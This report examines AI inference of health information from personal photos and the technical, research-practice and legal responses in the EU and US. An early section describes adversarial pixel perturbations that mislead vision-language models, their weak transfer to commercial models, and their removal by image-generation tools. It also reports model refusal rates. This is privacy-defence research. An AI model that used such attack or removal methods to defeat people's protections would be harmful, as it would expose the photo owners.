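Some researchers try to protect photos without removing anything visible. A digital image stores the red, green and blue in each pixel as numbers, usually from 0 to 255. A program can change these numbers slightly in a pattern that people barely notice but that alters a model's answers.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, call their version adversarial shielding. Their program gives a model a photo with several private questions, such as one about the owner's health, and several harmless ones. It calculates which pixel changes would make answers like "Unknown" more likely for the private questions and less likely for the harmless ones. It then changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats both steps up to 1,200 times, keeping every pixel value within 6 of its original. The researchers tested the method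 on 522 photos and three openly available models.

| Model | Private questions answered, before and after | Other questions answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 77.5% → 23.6% | 95.2% → 90.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 93.6% → 13.6% | 97.0% → 94.7% |
| Otter | 93.1% → 24.8% | 93.4% → 88.6% |

The share of health questions answered fell from 94% to 24% for photos without people and from 90% to 19% for photos with people. These figures count both right and wrong answers, so they don't show how many correct guesses the method prevented. The protection also falls short of what a photo's owner needs, because nobody knows in advance what a stranger will ask. InstructBLIP answered 31.6% of private questions that the program had not used, and Otter answered 36.0%.

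The main weakness is that a photo altered to mislead one model gave little protection against the others, and a photo's owner can't choose which model a stranger uses. Fan and colleagues found that the protection carried over only weakly even between BLIP2 and InstructBLIP, which have similar designs.

In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) tried to make the protection carry over to other models. Their method targets age, gender, race, eye colour and weight. It removed 60% to 86% of the words about these traits from descriptions by the three open models used to design the changes. It also made the models worse at ordinary questions, with InternVL3's accuracy on a general test falling from 60.6% to 45.5%. This could matter to blind people who rely on automatic descriptions.

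Commercial models were harder to mislead. Image changes designed on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL reduced trait words by 26% for GPT-4o, 35% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and only 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of the reduction came from making the image noisier. Random noise of the same strength reduced trait words by 13% for GPT-4o and 21% for Claude, and didn't help against Gemini. All three models now have more capable successors, which Xing and colleagues don't report testing.

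Protection also has to survive the compression that platforms apply to photos. Xing and colleagues report that their method still protects photos after routine re-encoding. Fan and colleagues didn't test compression. *DP^2-VL* (2026), which addresses the different threat of models trained on a person's photos, found that JPEG compression left only part of the protection.

*Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) reports a stronger result, with image changes that cut models' average performance on sensitive traits by 45%. But someone who suspects that a photo is protected can try to remove the protection first. Pleimling, Abdullah and Balde (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, defeated six protection schemes using ordinary image-generation models and a simple text prompt. Those schemes guard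 against deepfakes and the copying of artists' styles, so the result may not apply fully to health inference, though the removal method is general.

The owner has to choose the changes before posting a photo, but a stranger can save it and try again later with a newer model. Cropping the test strips out of the kitchen photo is more reliable than blurring them, because it leaves no pixels of the strips for a later model to analyse. In the *PrivMark* tests, an ordinary blur removed 55% of trait words on one model but only 1.5% on another.

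### Permission to see the photos

Editing photos before posting them doesn't protect against an app that can read the camera roll, where the originals are. Android's permission screen names the data an app is requesting, but Android doesn't require the developer to explain the request. Apple requires an explanation but sets few rules for its content, and developers mostly describe the benefits.

Radway and colleagues, who built Priva-See, want both systems to require a reason and state the privacy consequences. A request for location could include a warning that the app can probably work out where the user lives and works. A similar warning for photos might mention health. The researchers also want phones to check new photos with a model that runs on the device. The phone could then suggest, for example, moving a picture of a medical bill to a hidden album.

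Their third proposal is a log of every item an app opens. Apple's current report shows that an app used the camera roll, but not which photos it read. The log would expose an app that, like Priva-See, looked for private folders first. But it would only help after the app had read the photos, and it couldn't show what the developer did with them later. Apple and Google rely on developers' declarations for that, because they can't inspect the developers' servers.

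The evidence for these proposals is indirect. People became less willing to share their camera roll after Priva-See showed them guesses about themselves, but no one in the study saw the proposed warnings. A general warning about health would probably affect people less than a correct guess about their own medication. Giving an app access only to selected photos seems more dependable, since it works even if the owner ignores the warnings. Priva-See accepted access to as few as ten photos, so participants could have chosen ones that revealed little about them.

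### Vetted access for researchers

Researchers often have too little access to social media data, because platforms have closed many of the routes to it. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that X withdrew its free research access in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms, a year later.

The European Union's Digital Services Act offers a legal route to platform data. Its Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of covered services in August 2026. Paragraph 12 of the article covers public data, such as open posts. Paragraph 4 covers data that outsiders can't see, which could include how a platform profiles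 its users.

The conditions for getting non-public data are strict. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summarises them from a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Applicants must work at an academic institution, have no commercial interest and study a "systemic risk" to the EU, such as harm to fundamental rights or to children. They must also show that they can't get the data elsewhere, assess the risks to the people in it and meet security standards. They have to apply separately for each platform, and the regulator in the platform's home country, usually Ireland, makes the final decision.

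By mid-September 2026, the regulators had approved no requests for non-public data. Many applications for public data had also failed or were still under review, and platforms disagreed about what counts as public. X may become more open. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted its plan for giving researchers access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026).

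This vetting should keep insurers and data brokers from using Article 40 to get people's photos. It doesn't stop them from copying public posts in other ways, or limit what the platforms themselves infer. Article 40 also wouldn't suit every health study, because it is meant for studying risks connected with the platforms. Research on whether a platform shows alcohol adverts to heavy drinkers would probably fit the rules better than a map of drinking by region. No requests for non-public data have been approved, so it is too early to say how well the vetting protects the people in that data.

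### Handling photos during a study

Researchers can reduce the risk by tagging photos on the owner's phone and collecting only the tags. The 2016 county study instead sent its images to a commercial tagging service, and Ma and colleagues' app sent photos to OpenAI. Ma and colleagues relied on OpenAI's statement that it doesn't train its models on such data. They had considered running a model on participants' phones, but judged this impractical because of the model's accuracy, the technical work and the burden on participants. Running a model on a phone is probably easier now. Priva-See uploaded photos to a secure university computing cluster that ran openly available models, so no AI company received them.

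Tagging photos on the phone keeps the images away from other companies, but the tag "test strips" reveals as much as the picture does. Sending only what the study needs, such as whether a photo shows an alcoholic drink, protects people better than sending every tag. However, researchers then can't ask new questions of the same photos or easily check whether the software misclassified lemonade as beer.

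Dropping labels for people removes words such as "drunkard" and "caucasian" from the data. In a study of drinking, this should reduce accuracy only a little, since several of the strongest predictors in the county study were objects, such as "glass" and "beverage", but nobody seems to have measured the loss. The remaining data could still be harmful, because most of the clues in the Reddit photos that Tömekçe and colleagues tested were objects.

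Covering the people in the image itself hides more about them, but it can make the image useless. In one comparison in the *PrivMark* study, masking people with boxes removed at least 98% of the words about their traits from the models' descriptions. But those descriptions had very little in common with the ones of the original photos, because the people filled so much of the picture.

Deleting photos after tagging limits what a hacker can steal and what later researchers can do with them. Priva-See deleted each participant's raw data after producing its guesses, and deleted the guesses from its server after the phone had downloaded them. Ma and colleagues didn't store photos but recorded the model's output, which could name the place in a photo. Deleting a photo protects people little if researchers keep what they inferred from it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the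 DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the board of Europe's privacy regulators, also mention collecting as little data as possible as a way for large platforms to reduce risks to their users.

Ethics review can make such intentions binding. For Priva-See, the university's review board examined the encryption, the limits on who could see the data and how long the team would keep it. The researchers also withheld the exact instructions they gave the models, to make the system harder to copy. Such precautions are good practice, but there is little evidence on how much harm ethics review prevents, and most health studies of public posts report no full review. Companies that profile their users for advertising generally don't need a university's approval.

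### When a model refuses

Refusals by 2024 models were unreliable. Newer models still differ greatly in how often they refuse, as GPT-5 and the Qwen models did in the re-identification test. Xing and colleagues showed three open models unprotected photos and asked direct questions about traits such as race and weight. LLaVA-1.5 refused 3% of the questions, Qwen2.5-VL 9% and InternVL3 54%.

A model that refuses to estimate someone's weight may still mention it when asked to describe the photo. To find out how the two behaviours are related, Xing and colleagues compared the numbers inside three models as they processed pairs of responses. One set of pairs contrasted refusing a question with answering it, and the other contrasted a neutral description with one that mentioned personal traits. The average difference within each set gives a direction, and the two directions were nearly at right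 angles in all three models. Pushing a model towards refusal therefore does little to keep traits out of its descriptions, so developers would have to train and test both behaviours.

Refusals protect information about habits less well than information about weight. A model can decline to say whether a man drinks too much, but it can hardly refuse to mention the wine in his dinner photos. Anyone could collect the model's descriptions of those photos over a few months and count the evenings with wine.

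Providers can also forbid such uses in their terms. Radway and colleagues found that Apple's policy for its on-device models doesn't explicitly prohibit developers from using them to extract sensitive information about users. Google's rules for generative AI forbid handling personal data without "legally-required consent", but this rule may not cover an app like Priva-See, whose users consent to sharing their photos. The researchers knew of no Google policy that specifically bans using Gemini models to infer private information, and they recommend explicit bans.

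A clear ban would let a provider cut off a customer who profiles people's health, but the provider would first have to notice the profiling. A request to describe a dinner photo looks the same whether it comes from the photo's owner or from an insurer. A ban has even less effect on models that people run on their own computers, since no provider sees those requests.

### What to leave out of a paper

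Researchers who publish totals often set a minimum group size, such as ten people, and leave out any figure based on fewer. If only three photos in a county have the tag "drunkard", this keeps readers from tracing the label to a particular person. The minimum should apply to people rather than photos, because one person could post ten pictures of beer.

A minimum group size for published results doesn't stop someone from subtracting one published total from another to get the result for a smaller group. It also fails when everyone in a group has the same trait. If a study reports that all 12 regulars at a bar show signs of heavy drinking, the group is large enough to publish, but anyone who knows one of the regulars learns that this person shows signs of heavy drinking.

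When researchers publish examples, they can reword captions and replace real photos with artificial ones. Rewording stops readers from finding a post by searching for the exact phrase. It is less certain to work against AI agents, which can match people by what they wrote about, so researchers should also remove unusual details. The Priva-See study let participants decide what to disclose about each of the model's guesses, either by sharing the model's own words or by writing a summary with as much detail as they liked.

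Artificial photos don't lead back to real accounts and can show exactly what a paper needs to explain. Akcay and colleagues used them for their whole survey, but warn that people may react differently to real photos. Artificial photos may also be too tidy for testing a tagging system. Fan and colleagues used real photos from an existing public collection, but didn't record anyone's actual traits. They labelled only which traits could be inferred, how strongly the photo suggests each one, and from which clues. Other researchers can use these labels to test whether a model refuses to answer, but not whether its answer would have been right.

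### Adding noise to the counts

Differential privacy offers protection against subtraction. It is a mathematical guarantee that a published result hardly depends on any one person's data, and it usually works by adding random noise. Let D be a collection that includes a woman's photos, and D′ the same collection without them. A publishing method M meets the guarantee with privacy parameter ε if, for every set S of possible results,

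P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

and the same is true with D and D′ swapped. With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.72 times as likely with her photos as without them. Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 10% chance that her photos are in the collection, which is odds of 1 to 9. After seeing the result, the colleague's odds can be at most 2.72 to 9, or about 23%. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

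For counts, the noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution, which makes small errors likely and large ones increasingly rare. Its scale, b, is the largest change one person could make to the count, divided by ε, and its standard deviation is √2 × b. If researchers keep at most five images per person, removing someone can change the count for "glass" by at most five. With ε = 1, b is 5 and the standard deviation is about 7.

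Publishing the counts for all tags requires far more noise. If the software gives each image up to 20 tags, one person's five images can change the counts by 5 × 20 = 100 in total. The noise added to each count then has a scale of 100 and a standard deviation of about 141.

The next table shows what this means for a county with 2,000 images. The counts are invented.

| Tag | True count | Noise when publishing only this count | Noise when publishing all counts |
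|---|---|---|---|
| food | 1,000 | 0.7% of the count | 14% of the count |
| glass | 300 | 2.4% | 47% |
| beer | 60 | 12% | 236% |
| syringe | 4 | 177% | 3,536% |

If the researchers publish only the "glass" count, it will be within 15 of the true figure 95% of the time. Readers would learn that about 14% to 16% of the photos show a glass, which is accurate enough for most purposes. If the researchers publish every count, the 95% range for "glass" widens to 0 to 600 photos, or 0% to 30% of the total, and only the counts for very common tags such as "food" remain useful.

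The noise distorts the counts of rare tags most, and some tags would seem to be present when they aren't. With the larger amount of noise, a tag that isn't on any photo has an 18% chance of getting a count above 100. If 1,500 of the 1,750 tags from the 2016 study were absent from a county, about 276 of them would seem to be on more than 100 photos there.

Comparing counties becomes harder too, since both figures contain noise. Suppose one county has 300 photos with a glass and another has 240. If the researchers publish one tag, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 10, so the gap of 60 remains clear. If they publish all the tags, the standard deviation is 200, and the gap can't be distinguished from noise.

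Researchers can avoid much of this by deciding in advance what they need. They could publish only the number of photos with at least one drink tag ("glass", "beer" or "wine"). One person could still change that number by only five, so a standard deviation of 7 would be enough. Larger collections also help, because the noise doesn't grow with the number of photos. If 30,000 of 200,000 photos from 100 counties show a glass, noise of 141 changes the overall count by only about 0.5%, although this total can no longer be used to compare counties.

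Repeated publication weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. Updating the "glass" count every week for a year with ε = 1 each time gives a total of 52, which leaves practically no guarantee. Keeping the yearly total at 1 would require 52 times as much noise in each update, with a standard deviation of about 368.

The limit of five images also protects only the people who post. A bartender could appear in the background of hundreds of customers' photos, and removing one customer's images would leave the bartender in the others. To protect such people in the same way, researchers would have to recognise them across photos, which would itself invade their privacy. Someone who uses two accounts could also affect the count twice as much as the calculation allows.

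### People who were never in the data

Suppose 10,000 volunteers share their photos and their answers to a questionnaire about drinking. Researchers train a model on this data with differential privacy, and it learns that people who post photos of wine on most evenings tend to drink more. They publish the model, and an insurer applies it to the public photos of a man who never took part.

The guarantee limits how much a model trained with his data can differ from one trained without it. He contributed no data, so the two models are the same and the guarantee holds perfectly for him. The insurer's estimate comes from a pattern shared by thousands of volunteers and from photos he posted himself. Even if he had volunteered, withdrawing would have made almost no difference to the estimate.

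Adding more noise would protect the man only by making the model less accurate for everyone. Suppose the best weight for wine photos is 20 and the noise changes it to 19.6. That may be enough to hide any one volunteer's contribution, but it lowers the wine part of the man's score by just 2%. Even when the volunteers are protected, a more accurate model of the population allows more accurate estimates about people outside the study. Protecting this man would require keeping his photos from the insurer or stopping the insurer from using the estimate.

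## How does the law treat health information inferred from photos?

In Europe, the law may stop an insurer from estimating a stranger's drinking from public photos, depending largely on whether the estimate counts as health data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Article 4(15) defines "data concerning health" as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal their health status. Article 9 bars organisations from processing special categories of data, which include data on health, race, religion, politics and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies.

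Neither article mentions drinking or exercise. However, one of the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, includes information on "disease risk" in health data, whatever the source. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European privacy regulators that preceded today's European Data Protection Board (EDPB), had discussed the same idea in its 2015 advice on health apps. Its examples included obesity, smoking, excessive drinking and any other information that points to a proven or commonly perceived risk of disease. Inactivity fits that description too. The regulators added that a conclusion about someone's health is health data even if it is wrong.

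Not all lifestyle information counts as health data. Step counts from a single walk normally wouldn't, if the app can't combine them with anything else about the user. By the same reasoning, "drank a beer on Sunday" isn't health data, but "drinks too much" probably is. Labels in between are harder to classify. In the Dartmouth study, a single evening of drinking could get someone labelled "high-risk". That label is weak evidence of disease, but an insurer would read it as a warning about health, which is a good reason for the law to treat it as health data.

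### Three rulings on indirect clues

In three rulings since 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has applied Article 9 to information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly.

The first case, known as OT, concerned the director of a publicly funded environmental organisation in Lithuania. According to the CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the country's ethics commission found in 2018 that he had broken the law by not filing a declaration of private interests. The form asked for his partner's name, gifts worth more than €150 and transactions above €3,000, and the commission published much of the information from these declarations online. Lithuanian law barred it from publishing explicit statements about a person's health or sex life. But the court in Vilnius pointed out that a partner's name can show that someone lives with a person of the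 same sex.

The CJEU held that publishing the name of someone's partner is processing of special category data, because the name can reveal sexual orientation. According to Pinsent Masons' *Data attributes revealing sensitive personal data can be 'special category' data*, Article 9 covers data from which someone can work out a sensitive fact by comparison or deduction. The same reasoning extends to health, according to *Special category data by inference* on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. A program that estimates drinking from photos makes this kind of deduction, but four glasses on a table are much weaker evidence of someone's drinking than a partner's name is of their sexual orientation.

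The second ruling, Meta v Bundeskartellamt (2023), made weak evidence less of an obstacle to applying Article 9. In 2019 Germany's competition authority had ordered Meta, then called Facebook, to stop combining people's accounts with data from other websites and apps without their consent. Some of those sites dealt with health, politics or gay dating. The CJEU held that linking visits to such sites with a user's account falls under Article 9 if it reveals sensitive information about the user or anyone else. This applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. An insurer therefore can't avoid Article 9 by arguing that its drinking estimates are often wrong.

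The third case began as a dispute between two German pharmacists. One sold medicines through Amazon under the name Lindenapotheke, and customers entered their names, addresses and orders. The other sued, arguing that these were health data and that the seller needed consent. The medicines required no prescription, and people also buy painkillers for relatives or to keep at home. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, therefore thought that the orders revealed too little about the buyer's health to count as health data.

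Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR* reports that under the CJEU's *Lindenapotheke* judgment (2024), purchase data are health data if they allow conclusions about the health of an identifiable person. The court accepted that the medicine would only probably be for the customer, but did not say how probable a conclusion has to be. This matters for photos because a flag from the Dartmouth model is weak evidence where few people are at risk. Since the Meta ruling also covers incorrect information, such a flag is probably still health data when a company presents it as a finding about a named person.

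### Applying the rulings to a party photo

A party photo under someone's name is personal data, but not necessarily health data. Under another recital, photographs are not automatically special category data. The EDPB wrote in its 2020 guidelines on video surveillance that footage of a person in a wheelchair or wearing glasses is special category data only if someone processes it to deduce sensitive information. The table applies this approach and the three rulings to what a company might hold about a named account.

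| What the company holds | Is it health data? |
|---|---|
| The party photo, stored for display | Usually not |
| The tag "glass" or "beverage" | Usually not |
| The tag "drunkard" | Arguably, because it describes a lasting habit |
| A count of evenings with alcohol, kept to judge the owner's drinking | Probably |
| A score for heavy drinking | Very probably |
| "May have diabetes", from test strips in a kitchen | Yes |

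The first two rows fit the rulings less well than the others. If purpose is irrelevant, as the CJEU said in the Meta case, a platform that stores a photo of test strips may be processing health data even if it never analyses the photo. Read literally, the ruling would require an exception for an enormous number of ordinary pictures. The EDPB's distinction between storing an image and analysing it is more workable, but the CJEU has not yet confirmed it for photos.

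According to Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, deleting the sensitive fields from a database may not be enough under this reasoning, because an AI system can recover the same information from proxies. A company would have to check what its system infers as well as what it stores. Changing a photo label from "drunkard" to "lifestyle group 7" would make no difference if the company still treated people in that group as heavy drinkers.

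The GDPR may not apply to someone who asks a chatbot about an ex-partner's drinking, because it exempts purely personal or household activities. The exemption ends if the person publishes the answer or uses it at work, and it doesn't cover the chatbot's provider.

### The exceptions

An organisation that relies on one of the ten exceptions in Article 9 also needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's interests.

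The first exception is explicit consent. People have to know what they are agreeing to and be able to refuse and withdraw, so accepting a platform's general terms isn't enough. A form like the one in the Dartmouth study comes close to meeting the legal standard, since participants could read in it that researchers would compare their posts with their answers about substance use.

Another exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", and an insurer that copies open Instagram posts would probably rely on it. In the Meta case, the CJEU read this exception narrowly. Visiting a website doesn't make anything public, and clicking a "like" button does so only if the user has clearly chosen, with full knowledge, to show the information to an unlimited number of people. Someone who writes "five years sober today" on an open account has made their recovery public. Someone who posts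 a party photo publicly has chosen to publish the picture, but it is much harder to argue that they chose to publish an estimate of their drinking, which didn't exist when they posted it.

The CJEU reached a similar conclusion in 2024, in a case the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta. Schrems had mentioned being gay at a public panel discussion. The court held that, even if this made the fact public, it did not entitle Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation obtained from outside its platform. A public photo of a glass discloses less than an explicit statement does, so it would hardly entitle a company to process data about the person's drinking.

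The research exception is the most useful one for health studies, but it requires an EU or national law with safeguards for the people concerned. Germany's law, for example, allows researchers to use health data without consent if the researchers' interests substantially outweigh those of the people in the data. The GDPR also excuses researchers from informing each person when that would take disproportionate effort. A European team could therefore probably repeat the 2016 county study lawfully without contacting every owner, but it would need to replace names with codes where possible, limit access and document its reasons. An insurer could not avoid the ban simply by describing its pricing model as research.

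### When a total stops being personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Under one of its recitals, a person is identifiable if the holder of the data, or someone else, has means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, considering the cost, the time and the available technology. In Breyer (2016), a case about internet addresses, the CJEU said that a method doesn't count if the law forbids it or if it takes such disproportionate effort that the risk of identification is insignificant.

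A statement that 15% of a large county's photos show a glass easily passes this test, but the photos themselves fail it because they include faces, account names and locations. The GDPR therefore applies while researchers collect, tag and count the photos, but not to the published percentage. The regulation describes statistical results as aggregate data that nobody uses for decisions about a particular person. If an insurer records a county's drinking rate in an applicant's file as the applicant's own risk, the figure becomes personal data about them and the GDPR applies again.

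A file of photo tags without names is less identifying than a photo but more identifying than a percentage. In EDPS v SRB, decided in September 2025, the CJEU considered comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The EU's bank resolution board had sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names. The court held that coded data can be personal for the sender, who has the key, but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. A file that lists only counties and tags may thus be anonymous for most people who download it, but it would not be for someone who can match the tags to photos they already have.

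Whether data counts as anonymous can also change over time, because the legal test depends partly on the cost of identifying people and the technology available. In an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, an AI agent could search for the author of anonymous posts for a few dollars, which is difficult to call a disproportionate effort. A dataset that was anonymous in 2016 may no longer be, and researchers can't recall the copies they have already shared.

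In December 2024 the EDPB said that an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract those data from it. A regression whose weights are numbers such as 20 for "glass" clearly meets this condition. The GDPR therefore does not apply to the weights themselves, but it does apply as soon as a company uses them to score somebody.

### Decisions and remedies

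Someone wrongly labelled a heavy drinker by software can ask the company for a copy of their data, have errors corrected and object to some uses. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company generally can't let software alone make a decision that seriously affects someone, and the conditions are stricter if the decision uses special category data. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A broker that sold drinking scores to insurers might therefore be responsible as well as the insurers.

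Compensation is possible but uncertain. The Austrian postal company had estimated people's party preferences from demographic data, and one man sued for €1,000 because the label he received upset him. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that a GDPR breach alone doesn't entitle anyone to compensation. The claimant must have suffered harm, although it doesn't have to be serious. People also have to know about a label before they can make a claim over it.

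### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. None of the changes to the GDPR is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Negotiations between the two can't start until then. They may be slow, because the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

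A Commission draft leaked in early November 2025 would have removed most inferred data from Article 9 by limiting the special protection for traits such as health to data that "directly" reveal them. The rulings about partners' names and medicine orders would have lost much of their effect, and an estimate of someone's drinking from party photos would have become ordinary personal data. The Commission left this change out of its official proposal. Like that proposal, the Council of the EU's February draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), added exceptions to Article 9 without narrowing the categories of protected data.

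The official proposal included a new definition of personal data, under which information would not be personal for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if a later recipient could. A company could have analysed photos labelled with code numbers instead of names, without the GDPR applying, and passed the results to someone who had the names. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected this definition after objections from the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor.

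A new article on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, keeps part of the idea. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that such data would not be personal for a third party that can't identify anyone, but would become personal again if that party passed them to someone who can. This closes the gap in the example of photos under code numbers. A firm that processes data on another's behalf would always remain subject to the GDPR.

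The Council's position would add an Article 88bis confirming that companies can rely on a legitimate interest to process ordinary personal data when they develop or operate AI. A separate, narrower exception would cover special category data, but only if they end up in the training material incidentally. A company that finds health data there would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

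The June draft of this position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would limit the exception to developers who did not intend to process sensitive data and had tried to filter them out. The exception would not apply when the sensitive data are necessary for the purpose, or to data that users give a system after its release. On that wording, it would cover a developer who trains a general image model on a huge collection that happens to include some photos of test strips. It would not cover a developer who builds a tool to detect problem drinking from party photos, or an insurer that uploads an applicant's photos to a chatbot.

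Filtering out every photo that reveals something about health would be awkward, because a developer would first have to examine each photo for signs of illness, which is the inference the law is meant to limit. The exception also does little for people outside the training data, because a model can learn what test strips are from advertisements and then recognise them in a photo of anyone's kitchen.

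The privacy organisation noyb, which Schrems founded, strongly opposes the Council's text. It argues in *AI* (2026) that Article 88bis would make almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI", including old posts by people who have never used an AI product. It adds that the article's safeguards, such as the right to object, already exist. Cornelißen, by contrast, reads the text as still requiring companies to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. The June draft supports that reading, since it excludes cases where a person's interests or rights override the company's.

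Other critics think the reform doesn't go far enough. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) had recommended adopting the Commission's provisions on legitimate interest and incidental sensitive data. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's objections, however, mostly concerned trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

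The dispute over Article 88bis matters less for photos if inferred health information keeps its special status. A drinking score inferred from photos would then need one of the exceptions in Article 9, not just a legitimate interest. If Parliament or the Commission brought back the word "directly" during the negotiations, the same score would need only a legitimate interest.

### What the AI Act bans

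The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. One ban covers systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, such as the measurements of a face, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Health is not on this list, so this ban does not cover a tool that estimates body weight from a face.

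A face-based health tool would probably count as "high-risk" rather than banned. The high-risk category includes biometric systems that infer sensitive traits but fall outside the ban, as well as AI for pricing life and health insurance. Providers have to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The rules on biometrics don't apply to the analysis of most photos of drinking or food, because a system that counts wine glasses uses no biometric data.

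The ban on scraping also covers only AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or security cameras. Copying a million restaurant photos to count drinking glasses doesn't create such a database, even if faces appear in the background, but the GDPR would still apply to the copying.

### Why HIPAA rarely reaches photos

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its best-known health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers most healthcare providers, health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical bills, and companies that work for them. It protects a photo of a rash in a patient's file. If the patient posts the same photo on Instagram, neither Instagram nor a stranger who copies it has any duties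 under HIPAA. HIPAA also doesn't cover life insurers, employers, data brokers or most apps.

Data can meet HIPAA's standard for removing identities in two ways. The first is to delete 18 kinds of identifier, including full-face photos, exact dates and any area smaller than a state, apart from the first digits of some ZIP codes. A record with a county and a list of tags would fail this checklist, however little it revealed. The second way is to have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. The checklist is easier to apply than the EU test, which depends on the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, but it doesn't adapt when software becomes able to recognise details such as a particular kitchen.

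### Washington and California

Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023 to cover health data that HIPAA does not, and most of it took effect in March 2024. The act protects information that identifies a consumer's past, present or future health status. This expressly includes information that a company derives from other data by algorithms or machine learning, and the act defines "collect" to include "infer". A company needs consent to collect such data unless the data are necessary for something the consumer has requested, and it needs a signed authorisation to sell them.

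The state's attorney general gives the example of a shop that assigns customers a "pregnancy prediction score". A record of buying ordinary toiletries does not count as health information, but the score is protected. By the same reasoning, a party photo would presumably not be protected but a drinking score inferred from it would be, at least if the score describes a health problem rather than a preference for wine.

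The act may not cover inferences from public photos, because it excludes information that a company reasonably believes a consumer has lawfully made available to the general public through widely distributed media. An insurer or broker could argue that an open Instagram post fits this description. The consumer could reply that they never made public the score inferred from the post. The consumer's argument fits the act better, since the act treats inferring information as a kind of collecting, but a court would need to confirm this. Consumers can sue under the act themselves. The first such case, which a user brought against Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data from phone apps. The act does not apply to government agencies, and it exempts some data that credit-reporting law and insurance privacy rules already cover.

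California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour or predispositions. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a business for their data are entitled to see these inferences, even if the business drew them from public sources. Washington's act is unclear on inferences from public sources. Under the California opinion, a business doesn't have to reveal how it made an inference if the method is a trade secret.

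Californians can also limit how businesses use sensitive information, including health information. But this right does not apply to data that a business collects without intending to infer characteristics about a person, so a photo service that only stores pictures of test strips has fewer duties than one that searches them for signs of diabetes. The CJEU declined to make this distinction in the Meta case. The distinction suits photos better than the CJEU's approach, although it depends on companies being truthful about their purposes.

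California has begun to enforce these rules against companies that reveal people's health indirectly. In 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after the attorney general accused it of sharing with advertisers the titles of articles people had read, some of which suggested a diagnosis. In January 2026 the state's privacy agency announced a $45,000 fine against Datamasters for selling lists of people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and drug addiction without registering as a data broker. Since August 2026, registered brokers have had to process deletion requests that residents submit through a single state website.

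### Federal cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices anywhere in the country, even where no health privacy law applies. Its most relevant case involved the location broker Gravy Analytics. In December 2024 the FTC accused the company of unfairly selling sensitive inferences, including ones about medical conditions, that it had drawn from people's movements. The commission treated the inferences as a separate problem from the sale of the raw data. A similar complaint could apply to inferences drawn from photos of bottles instead of visits to a clinic.

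Two other FTC cases are related, one involving health information and the other photos. In 2024 the FTC acted against Monument, an online service for treating alcohol addiction, which had promised confidentiality but told advertising platforms which users had signed up for treatment. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app that had turned on face recognition by default for most users and kept photos after people closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and also the models it had trained on users' pictures, so it could no longer benefit from what its software had learned.

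Monument had a confidential relationship with its users, and Everalbum had made promises to its own. A stranger who analyses public posts usually has no such relationship with the people who posted them and has made them no promises, so the FTC would have to argue that the inference is unfair in itself. The Gravy case supports that argument, but it ended in a settlement, so it set no binding precedent.

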